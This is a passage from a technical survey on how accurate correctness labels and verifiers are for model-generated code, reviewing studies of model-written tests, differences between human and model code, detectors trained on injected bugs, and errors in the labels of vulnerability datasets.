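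The model may make these errors even when it understands the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex had correctly solved, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. On such problems, labels based on the model's specification could be less accurate than its code. Asking the model to check its own specifications helped only partly, since it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

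### Filtering synthetic code with model-written tests

Most code has no formal specification, so developers who generate training data often have a model write tests instead. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of tests affects what a model learns. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programming problems, the tests and the solutions. For each experiment, the researchers normally kept 70,000 problems with solutions that had passed, added the same amount of public code from sources such as APPS, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the number of examples was fixed, a stricter filter changed only which examples the model saw.

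They first varied the difficulty of the tests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the "minimal" tests from the problem description alone. For the "structured" tests, it also received a solution and the minimal tests, and had to target edge cases. For the "contrastive" tests, it received several solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail. Structured tests raised the share of benchmark problems solved by 3 percentage points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added another point.

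Going from one test per problem to two raised the score by 3 points, but using three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had mainly removed harder problems, which can lower scores. A training set with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones produced scores 6 points higher than one with the proportions reversed.

Many of the discarded solutions may have been correct. Programming experts reviewed 300 Python examples, 100 of which had failed the minimal tests. They judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests that junior experts wrote themselves. The model's tests and the experts' tests agreed hardly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The junior and senior experts' tests agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.77, but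 the senior experts had started from the junior experts' tests.

Gureja and colleagues also tried accepting solutions that failed some of their tests. Requiring a solution to pass 60% to 80% of its tests generally gave better results than requiring it to pass all of them. A simple calculation shows why a lower threshold might help. Suppose each problem has four tests, and a correct program has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Suppose also that a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing a strong test and an 80% chance of passing a weak one.

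| Program | Passes all four tests | Passes at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 95% |
| Wrong, strong tests | 6% | 31% |
| Wrong, weak tests | 41% | 82% |

If half of all solutions are correct, lowering the threshold from four tests to three reduces the share of kept programs that are correct from 91% to 75% with strong tests. With weak tests, the share falls from 62% to 54%, which is little better than not filtering. In both cases the lower threshold keeps far more of the correct programs, and these may include solutions to harder problems. The experiments fit this pattern, though the differences are small enough that they could be chance. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% gained about a point with structured tests and lost half a point with minimal ones.

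The correctness of the training solutions still mattered. For 41,000 problems, Gureja and colleagues compared training on solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average with training on solutions to the same problems that passed 5%. Training on the first set gave scores 3 points higher.

They also replaced the tests with model judges, and the resulting training data was about as good as the data from the structured tests. Yet the programs the judges selected overlapped by only about a third with those the structured tests selected. Filters that accept quite different programs can evidently lead to similar scores, so a good score after training is weak evidence that the labels were accurate.

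### When the code and its tests share a mistake

A model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in its solution and its tests. In the duplicates task from the first section, the user might want to keep one copy of each number, while the model removes every number that occurs more than once. Tests based on the same misunderstanding would pass the model's wrong program and fail a correct one. More such tests would only make the wrong label look more certain.

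In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much worse a model's tests are when the model has already seen faulty code. They collected incorrect programs that five models had written for three sets of Python tasks, and kept those that failed at most half of the reference tests. Models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it.

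Tests based on the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, they detected about 14%. Giving the model both the description and the code was only about 2 points better than giving it the code alone, so the model seems to have relied mainly on the code. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap.

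This gap probably arose because the models took the faulty program's output as the expected answer. Their tests often used inputs on which the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs, but still failed to detect the fault. The number of tests and the share of the program's lines they ran do not explain the gap. When the faulty code was in the same conversation, four of the five models wrote more tests than they did from the description alone, and the share of lines run differed by less than 2 percentage points for every model. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. When models were given buggy code, only 2.98% of their tests failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

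This seems to conflict with Gureja and colleagues' result, since their structured tests came from a model that had seen a solution. But those tests also built on an earlier set and targeted edge cases, which may have outweighed the harm from seeing the solution. Gureja and colleagues also measured the score after training, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues counted the faults that tests found in a set of incorrect programs. Tests can improve a training set overall and still miss most of the errors that the model that wrote them tends to make.

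A model that writes tests in a new conversation, from the description alone, can't copy errors from the code. Even so, these tests missed three quarters of the faults, and a model that misreads the description the same way each time will still make the same mistake in the code and the tests. Using different models to write the tests might reduce such mistakes, but when Gureja and colleagues used three test writers instead of one, scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, fell by 1 point in Python and hardly changed in JavaScript.

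## How human-written and model-written code differ

A verifier trained on human code could do worse on a model's code, but only if the two differ in ways that affect the verifier's judgments. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) measured the differences by having models write their own versions of 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C.

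### One description, four versions

Improta and colleagues gave three models each human-written function's signature, which states its name and inputs, and its docstring, a short description of what it does. Two of the models were DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, open models with about 30 billion parameters each. The third was an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. Each model made one attempt at each function without seeing the human version or the rest of the project.

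Length is measured in lines of code, and branching by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. The figures for model-written code are averages over all three models.

| Language | Lines, human | Lines, models | Branching, human | Branching, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
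| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and had a little over half as much branching. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models left out error handling, input checks and unusual cases. This is plausible because the human programmers knew what the rest of the project needed, while the models had only a short description. But nobody tested whether the functions worked, so a short one could be concise or incomplete.

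An older comparison suggests that missing behaviour explains some of the gap. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) looked at models' correct solutions to HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests. These solutions were also shorter than the human reference solutions but had slightly more branching. The tasks are small exercises, so the result may not hold for functions from real projects.

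### How predictable the code is

The "naturalness" of code is how predictable it is to a language model. The model reads the code one token (a word or symbol) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that after `for i in`, it gives `range` a probability of 1/2 and `leftovers` a probability of 1/1,024. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so `range` has 1 bit of surprise and `leftovers` has 10. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over all N tokens:

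H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

Code with a lower H is more natural. Perplexity, which is 2^H, expresses H as a number of choices. If H is 5 bits, predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 32 equally likely tokens.

Improta and colleagues trained one simple statistical predictor on the pooled code of all the human programmers and one on each model's code. Each predicts a token from the five before it. On new code from the same source, the average surprise in Python was 5.1 bits for the human code, 5.3 for GPT-3.5 and 4.3 for DeepSeek-Coder. GPT-3.5's code was less predictable than the human code only because its names were more varied. When they replaced all names and constants with placeholders, the human code was the least predictable in all three languages. The models evidently reuse the same code structures more often than people do.

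The researchers then tested each predictor on the other authors' code. On human Python, the predictor trained on human code had a perplexity of about 33, while those trained on the models' code had 88 or 89. The predictor trained on GPT-3.5's code found DeepSeek-Coder's code easier to predict than GPT-3.5's own. To compare any two authors A and B, Improta and colleagues used the distance

d(A, B) = ½ [(H(A→B) − H(A→A)) + (H(B→A) − H(B→B))],

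where H(A→B) is the cross-entropy of A's predictor on B's code. This is the extra surprise that comes from using the wrong author's predictor. When they grouped the authors by this distance, the first division in every language separated the human code from that of all three models.

The distance may somewhat overstate how much human-written and model-written code differ, because human functions are about twice as long, which gave the predictor trained on human code about twice as much to learn from. But other evidence also points to a difference in style. According to *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025), earlier researchers found that surprise is spread more evenly across the tokens of model-written code, and used this to distinguish it from human code.

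### What the analysers flagged

Improta and colleagues counted defects with static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They used Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. To compare the languages, they sorted the tools' 834 rules into six classes by the kind of change that would fix the problem, such as correcting an assignment or adding a missing check. They used Semgrep to find security weaknesses and match each one to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

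| Warning | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Defect, Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Defect, C | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| Security, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Neither people nor models have consistently higher defect rates, but the kinds of defect differ. Nearly half of the warnings about human-written Java concerned algorithm problems, such as overly complicated control flow. Models more often left one of a function's inputs unused. In C, unused inputs made up 8% of the warnings for human code, 12% for gpt-oss, 22% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 32% for DeepSeek-Coder. The models were given the function's signature, which lists its inputs, so an unused input may mean that the model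 left out the behaviour that needed it.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had already reported the Python and Java results, from 507,044 functions. The 2026 paper extends that study and uses the same data for these languages, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. The 2025 paper reports that models produced, on average, about 22,000 more defective Java functions than people did. Of the three models, DeepSeek-Coder accounts for all of the excess, and the other two averaged about 7,000 fewer defective functions than people.

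### When a warning is not a bug

A static-analysis warning is a poor substitute for a correctness label. Static analysis can flag a correct function, for example because it ignores one of its inputs, and can miss a function that returns the wrong number.

The most common warning about human Python code shows another problem. Pylint objects when code outside a class uses one of the class's internal parts, which programmers mark with an underscore. This rule alone produced 202,259 warnings, or 47% of the total for human Python. Some of them may be a result of how the dataset was made. Consider this method, which returns the number of items in a collection:

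```
def size(self):
    return len(self._items)
```

The method causes no warning inside its class, but as a separate function it looks like outside code accessing the class's internals, which triggers one. Improta and colleagues put each Java function inside a dummy class before checking it, but they describe no such step for Python. Without the rule against outside access, the total for human-written code falls from about 429,000 warnings to 227,000, much closer to GPT-3.5's 178,000.

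Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms mostly cancel out because the same tool checked every author's code. They accept that this fails where a rule reacts to one author's style, and give the underscore rule as an example. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) keeps the context by running analysers on real projects immediately before and after each AI-written change, to see which problems the change added or removed.

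### Security depends on the language

In both Python and Java, each of the three models wrote more functions with security warnings than people did, though Qwen2.5-Coder wrote only slightly more in Python. GPT-3.5's Python code had 13,419 warnings about possible command injection, where an attacker gets the program to run commands of their choosing, compared with 2,243 in the human-written Python. In Java, 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's warnings were about leftover debugging code or sensitive information written to logs.

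In C, human-written code had the most high-severity warnings (13,565), followed by code from DeepSeek-Coder (11,491), Qwen2.5-Coder (6,580) and gpt-oss (5,941). Most of the warnings in human code were about buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The models' code had fewer of these, but code from gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder had more warnings than human code about command injection and about errors that depend on the timing of events.

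Human-written C functions are also much longer than the models', which gives them more room for mistakes. A rough calculation from the average lengths gives 1.8 high-severity warnings per thousand lines for human C, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder. The models' apparent advantage in C therefore comes mostly from writing less code, which is a real advantage only if the shorter functions do everything the task requires.

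### Bugs that failed a test

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) studied code that had failed tests, which is closer to what a correctness label records. They examined 333 faulty Python functions that three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, wrote for tasks from real projects. Two researchers independently labelled each function, and a third settled disagreements. Together they identified ten types of bug.

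The most common type, with 21% of the labels, was misinterpretation, where the code does something other than what was described. Missed corner cases were next, at 15%. About 10% were calls to functions or other objects that don't exist, and another 10% were "silly mistakes", such as an `if` and an `else` that do the same thing. The proportions varied by model. Missed corner cases made up 24% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of the three, but only 6% for CodeGen, which made more syntax errors and silly mistakes.

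Tambon and colleagues then surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers who worked with such models. Respondents found missed corner cases the hardest bugs to diagnose and misinterpretations the hardest to fix. They also rated these two types the most complex, from which Tambon and colleagues infer that these types are the most like human bugs. Missed corner cases were most common in the strongest model, so the bugs of later models may be more like human ones.

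The study had no matching sample of human bugs, so the claim that people rarely make the other mistakes rests on the judgment of the researchers and respondents. People do type the names of nonexistent functions, but their code editors usually flag the error before anyone else sees the code.

The type of bug can also be a matter of opinion. In one task, Codex had to write a function that returns a program's command-line flags, separated by spaces. Its code sorted the flags alphabetically. Tambon and colleagues classed this as an unrequested addition that made the code wrong, but the description doesn't specify an order. Their explanation leaves out a clearer fault. The code keeps only the first form of each flag, so it would return `-h` but not the equivalent `--help`.

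Dou and colleagues sorted model bugs into three main types and 12 subtypes, and found that the proportions differed between the usual benchmarks and 140 tasks from real projects. Even a verifier trained on a model's own bugs could therefore encounter a different mix of bugs when the kind of task changes.

### A stronger model

The models in the main comparison were weak by the standards of 2026. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions, and most of the difference in size disappeared. Its functions were on average 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The share of its functions with a defect warning was also close to the human share in Python (63% for the model, 62% for humans) and C (69% and 72%), but somewhat higher in Java (65% and 58%).

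Across the three languages, Claude's functions were still more likely than the human ones to have a security warning (30% compared with 23%). The gap was largest in Python, where 7.5% of Claude's functions had a high-severity warning, compared with 1.5% of the human ones.

The choice of tasks may exaggerate these differences. Improta and colleagues picked functions for which code from at least two of the three older models had produced several warnings each, including at least one kind of warning in common. The human-written code only had to be valid and not trivial. A new model whose code tends to produce the same kinds of warnings would therefore compare worse with people on these tasks than on ordinary ones.

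### First drafts and finished code

The human functions came from published projects, where programmers may have revised them many times, while the models' functions were first drafts. Some of the differences may therefore come more from these circumstances than from whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated and human-written code from GitHub projects in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. In a manual check, 87 of 100 functions identified this way were AI-generated. For each piece of AI code, they looked for human code of similar length in the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. Across more than 50 measures, the AI and human code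 differed much less than in laboratory studies.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to developers using AI carefully. Their matching method may also be responsible. They looked for human code within 20% of the AI code's length, which removes most of the difference in length in advance and probably much of the difference in branching. Developers had also chosen which AI code to keep and may have edited it. A verifier used in training receives the policy's code before anyone has selected or edited it, so the laboratory comparison is closer to training in this respect.

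### Agents that submit whole changes

Coding agents can read a project, run its tests and revise their work, so their code may differ from a one-shot answer. Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the human ones were usually larger and touched more files. But *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median change in 391 Java projects was 93 lines with an agent and 52 without.

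The two samples cover different projects and mixes of agents. In the Java projects, pull requests written with agents became common only from mid-2025, so newer agents may also have made larger changes. In any case, the finding that models write half as much code doesn't hold for agents in general.

Corrections made after a merge give some indication of code quality. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that corrected an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of humans' had been corrected this way. Within the same projects, the odds of correction were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change also submitted 70% of the fixes to agents' code, so some of the gap may reflect a habit of submitting corrections separately.

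However, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers undid changes by Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people. Both results can be true, because developers may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined why studies disagree about how long agents' code lasts before someone modifies it. They analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works with less supervision, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that its code was modified sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. Only three showed this when they allowed for the fact that lines in one project often change together.

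Rahman and colleagues also found that a careless labelling method can create an apparent difference between human and model code. Labelling later changes by keywords in their descriptions suggested that Devin's code was modified for different reasons from human code. Labels from humans and from three language models did not confirm this difference.

All of these studies of merged code leave out the patches that maintainers rejected, so they provide little evidence about the failed attempts that a verifier must recognise during training.

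### What the differences mean for a verifier

Differences between human-written and model-written code do not by themselves make a verifier less accurate. A test suite runs the program, so style does not affect the result. A trained verifier could rely on signs of a bug that are the same in both kinds of code, but it may instead learn signs that work only for human code.

Predictability might be one difference. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites an earlier finding that code with defects was less predictable than correct code. Improta and colleagues found a very weak version of the same tendency in human code. After they adjusted for length, the correlation between unpredictable structure and the number of defect warnings was 0.05 or 0.06 in each language. For model-written Python, it was −0.18 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.14 for Qwen2.5-Coder, because the models' most predictable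 functions were often boilerplate that repeatedly triggered the same warnings. A verifier that had learned to suspect unusual code would therefore tend to suspect the wrong functions in these models' Python. But correlations this small would change few verdicts, and they concern analyser warnings rather than wrong results.

A verifier can also fail when the code is similar. Changing a 4 to a 5 in the ski-resort program makes it incorrect but leaves its length and branching the same, and no general rule about suspicious code would flag the change.

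## Bug detectors trained on injected bugs

A bug detector is a verifier that reads a function and predicts whether it contains a bug. Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers trained bug detectors on injected bugs as small as the one in the ski-resort program. Many detectors scored above 90% on test data made the same way as their training data, but on real software projects fewer than 10% of their warnings were right. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) traces this failure to two differences between the training data and real code, and presents a way to reduce the effect of both.

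### Labels at no cost

A script makes an incorrect example by changing one small part of a working function. It might turn `width * height` into `width * width` (a variable misuse) or `width + height` (a wrong operator), or turn `copy(source, target)` into `copy(target, source)` (swapped arguments). The original function serves as the correct example. Because the script inserted the bug, its location and repair are known. He et al. made about 150,000 such pairs for each of the three bug types, using functions from open-source Python projects.

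Unlike Hammond and Adam-Day, they did not run tests to confirm that the changed code fails, so some labels are wrong. The original function may already have a bug, or a swap may not change what the code does. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 to 10 in steps of 1 stops at the same point whether its condition is `i < 10` or `i != 10`. Richter (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, suspects that harmless swaps like this teach detectors to raise false alarms.

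### Different bugs, and far fewer of them

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) describes BugLab, a system meant to make inserted bugs harder to detect. One model learns to choose swaps that another model, the detector, will miss. When the researchers inspected 1,000 of the detector's warnings about real code, only 19 pointed to real bugs.

He and colleagues separated the causes by testing one variable-misuse detector on three sets of functions. The first set had 336 correct functions and 336 with inserted bugs, and the detector's results on it were close to perfect. They then replaced the inserted bugs with 336 natural ones from the history of real projects. Recall, the share of bugs the detector catches, fell by 56 percentage points. Precision, the share of its warnings that are right, fell by only 7 points, because the correct functions were unchanged and produced the same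 number of false alarms.

The last test used the same natural bugs but raised the number of correct functions to 61,539, and precision fell to 3%. The difference between injected and natural bugs therefore explains most of the missed bugs, and the rarity of natural bugs explains most of the false alarms.

Another detector from the study, also trained only on inserted bugs, caught 119 bugs. It wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions, which came to about 3,350 false alarms.

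The injected bugs probably differ in kind from real ones because the script picks its swaps at random. Programmers notice many such mistakes as they type, so the bugs that reach a project's history are the ones that looked right to somebody. When He and colleagues trained a different type of network on BugLab's more cleverly chosen bugs instead of random ones, it caught 51% of the natural variable misuses instead of 36%, but its precision stayed at about 1%.

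### Training in two phases

He and colleagues addressed this by training the detector in two phases, first on the large balanced set of inserted bugs and then on a few hundred natural bugs among a realistic number of correct functions. For variable misuse, the second set had 626 buggy functions and 118,888 correct ones.

With so many correct functions, easy cases could dominate the training. The researchers therefore used a focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss on each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the detector gives to the right label. An example with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0001, while one with p = 0.5 gets 0.25. The focal loss mattered less than the choice of training data. Without it, precision fell by 0.6 points for variable misuse and 3 points for wrong operators.

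The table compares ways of training the detector, all tested on natural bugs at the realistic rate. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Training data | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, balanced | 3.4%, 35.4% | 9.7%, 49.1% | 1.3%, 39.8% |
| Natural bugs, realistic rate | no warnings | 47.7%, 25.9% | no warnings |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7%, 24.1% | 13.0%, 41.6% | 2.0%, 32.9% |
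| Inserted, then inserted at realistic rate | 35.6%, 6.3% | 26.9%, 5.9% | 44.2%, 7.7% |
| Inserted, then natural at realistic rate | 64.8%, 13.7% | 52.3%, 44.0% | 73.7%, 5.7% |

For two of the three bug types, the detector learned nothing from natural bugs alone because there were too few of them. Mixing the sets also failed, because the inserted bugs far outnumbered the natural ones. The last two rows have the same rate of bugs in the second phase and differ only in whether those bugs are natural or inserted. Using natural bugs raised precision for all three types, and for wrong operators it raised recall from 6% to 44%.

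Some of the gain in precision comes from giving fewer warnings, since a detector that warns less often is usually right more often. He and colleagues therefore also compared average precision, which summarises the results over all possible warning thresholds. For variable misuse and wrong operators, two-phase training scored three to four times as high as training on inserted bugs alone or on the mixed set. For swapped arguments it had no clear advantage, so a stricter threshold might have raised precision as much as the second phase did. The 73.7% precision for swapped arguments also comes from only 19 warnings, of which 14 were correct.

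Richter independently tested a similar method, training a model first on inserted bugs and then on 33,000 natural bug fixes. This model found and repaired 39.0% of 2,028 natural Python bugs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained only on inserted bugs and 12.7% for one trained only on natural bugs. The second phase also lowered the model's repair rate on inserted bugs from 77.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that it had relied on features of inserted bugs that natural bugs don't share.

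Richter inserted artificial bugs into the same functions that developers had fixed, to test whether the surrounding code explained the gain. A model trained on these bugs reached only 27.7%, so the natural bugs themselves must have mattered. But Richter's second phase used equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, and the final model still flagged 29.5% of correct code. At the ratio in He and colleagues' test, one bug for every 183 correct functions, fewer than 2% of such a model's warnings would be correct even if it caught every bug.

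### Checking the warnings by hand

He and colleagues then ran their detectors on the latest versions of more than 1,000 other projects. They inspected 100 randomly chosen warnings of each type and sorted them into bugs, code-quality issues such as unused variables, and false alarms.

| Bug type | Total warnings | Bugs per 100 | Quality issues per 100 | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
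| Variable misuse | 427 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 2,102 | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, style warnings removed | 255 | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 203 | 17 | 3 | 80 |

They counted quality issues as correct warnings, which gives precisions of 60%, 86% and 20% for the three types. If only bugs count, the figures are 50%, 6% and 17%. These are still far better than 19 in 1,000, although the figure for swapped arguments is well below the 73.7% on the test set.

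One warning, in the image library imgaug, concerned a function that shifts an image by `x_px` and `y_px`. The function goes ahead if any of four conditions is true: `x_px < 0.0001`, `x_px > 0.0001`, `y_px < 0.0001`, or `x_px > 0.0001`. The fourth condition repeats the second but should be `y_px > 0.0001`.

The detector correctly suggested that the last `x_px` should be `y_px`. But the wrong variable hardly ever changes the result, because the first two checks test whether `x_px` is below or above 0.0001, and one of them succeeds unless `x_px` is exactly 0.0001. The programmer probably meant to skip very small shifts and left out two minus signs. A natural bug can appear alongside a more important mistake like this, whereas an inserted bug is normally the only mistake in its function.

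The 80 quality issues for wrong operators show a problem with the labels. Most were comparisons such as `x == None`, which usually works, although the Python convention is `x is None`. The detector flagged them because the training set contained such comparisons labelled as natural bugs.

### Who labels the natural bugs

Those labels came from version control, which stores a project's history as a series of changes called commits. He and colleagues searched for commits that reversed one of their swaps. If a developer had replaced one operator with another, the researchers labelled the old version buggy, even if the developer was only tidying up. They labelled other functions in the same projects correct, although some probably contain bugs that nobody has found.

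Another common method looks for the commit that introduced a bug. It starts from a fix and picks the last earlier commit that changed the same lines. Suppose Ana writes a wrong comparison, Ben later renames a variable on that line, and Chloe fixes the comparison. The method labels Ben's harmless change as the one that introduced the bug. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which only about half of the commits picked this way had introduced a bug, and another in which 14.3% of the labels were wrong even after extra filtering.

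Nam and colleagues instead collected reverted changes to single functions in 22 large C and C++ projects. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one, and its message usually identifies that commit. Developers also revert changes for policy or formatting reasons, so the researchers had GPT-4o classify each change three times from the commit messages and code, and kept only those it labelled defective every time. This cut 6,257 candidates to 3,164.

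Two of the researchers audited 100 of the "defective" labels and judged 92 correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. Judging separately, one had accepted 94 and the other 83. At first, 30% of the cases were ambiguous, mostly because the revert message gave no reason, so they tightened their rules to require an explicit link to a defect.

With a sample of 100, the true share of correct labels could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%. That is probably better than the earlier datasets, in which 14% to 50% of labels were wrong. But the auditors relied mainly on the commit messages, which GPT-4o had also read, so they mostly checked whether a developer had called the change faulty rather than whether it was. They did not audit the 10,268 "clean" labels. The method also discards most bugs, because developers fix bugs far more often than they revert the changes that caused them.

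### Do the models use the direction of a change?

Nam and colleagues trained four language models to predict which changes were defective, then altered the descriptions of the changes. Suppose a developer replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);` so that the program no longer crashes when `p` is empty. Swapping the old and new versions produces a change that reintroduces the crash. A model that had learned to recognise what a change does should then reverse its prediction.

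The tampering lowered F1 by at most 0.0126 in the two models that Nam and colleagues tested this way, even when they swapped the versions or reversed the marks for added and deleted lines. The researchers conclude that the models relied on superficial features of the code.

However, even before any tampering, the models did little better than a program that called every change defective. The best F1 was 0.397, and that program would score 0.38 because about 24% of the changes were defective. The result still suggests that these models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters, had not learned to use the direction of a change. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

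### One security fix, four labels

Datasets of security vulnerabilities have the best-measured label errors. Many of these datasets label a function's old version as vulnerable if the function was changed in a commit that fixed a vulnerability. One such commit to zstd, a compression library, added a missing check to one function and extra logging to three others. BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four as vulnerable.

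Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter rules. It accepts a function as vulnerable if it was the only function the commit changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability names it. It also accepts a function if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested these labels by running the code. For each of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, an AI agent tried to rebuild the project as it was before and after the fix and trigger the fault. The agent could reject a label only if it failed to trigger the fault, showed that the disputed code had run, and explained from the source why the function was not at fault. The audit cost about $60,000.

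| Dataset | Correct in small manual samples | Confirmed by running the code | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92%, depending on the rule | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The results for PrimeVul agree well with Ding and colleagues' manual check. For BigVul, Zhang and Chen's figure is higher partly because they counted a label as correct if the function had any real defect, even one unrelated to the reported vulnerability. Both figures imply a higher error rate than the roughly 30% that She and colleagues give as the worst case for a group of datasets that includes BigVul. The 30% figure may also cover "not vulnerable" labels, which are much more numerous.

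Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing what the agent had concluded. They agreed with at least 90% of its confirmations and 92% of its rejections in every dataset. On BigVul functions that other researchers had labelled by hand, the agent agreed with one team 77% of the time, as often as two human teams agreed with each other.

Detectors trained on BigVul learned to reproduce its labelling errors. LineVul, for example, had a precision of 91% by the original labels but 47% by the corrected ones. For every ten truly vulnerable functions it flagged, it also flagged about eight whose "vulnerable" label the audit had rejected. Retraining on corrected labels raised the F1 scores of four out of five detectors. But when Zhang and Chen excluded the rejected functions from the BigVul test, only one detector did better after retraining. The others had mostly learned to stop flagging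 the mislabelled functions and had not become better at finding vulnerabilities. Each comparison used a single training run.

Searching for wrong labels statistically takes less work, for instance by looking for examples where a trained model disagrees with the label. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five methods for coping with wrong labels. The methods were good at finding errors that the researchers had added, but struggled with errors already in the data. The bug detectors likewise did worse on real bugs than on injected ones.

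### Human bugs in human code

In He and colleagues' data, people wrote the functions, made the natural bugs and fixed them. The study shows that a detector trained on artificial bugs does badly on natural ones, but not how a detector trained on people's bugs would do on a model's. Mahmud (2026) used bugs written by models in *RTLReviewBench*. Twelve recent language models reviewed 42 hardware designs and missed the model-written bug in 28 of 504 cases, but the inserted bug in only 9 of 504. The comparison included no human bugs, so it does not show how a detector trained on those would do on a model's bugs either.

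Someone training a verifier for a particular policy could try the same two phases, replacing the bugs from project history with the policy's own failed programs. A few hundred natural bugs were enough for He and colleagues, and a policy can produce that many quickly, though tests or reviewers would have to label them. The realistic proportion of buggy programs would also be different. He and colleagues used roughly one buggy function for every 100 to 200 correct ones, but a policy early in training may get most of its programs wrong, and its error rate changes as it improves.

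## Bugs inserted by paid programmers: CriticGPT

The detectors built by He and colleagues learned from human mistakes in human code. For CriticGPT, OpenAI paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and a model's answer, then writes a critique pointing out errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on both the inserted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. Newer models have long since replaced the ones involved. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later code reviewer but was not suitable for deployment.

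OpenAI built CriticGPT to help human raters notice bugs in ChatGPT's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and its scores are then used to train the policy.

### Planting a bug in ChatGPT's code

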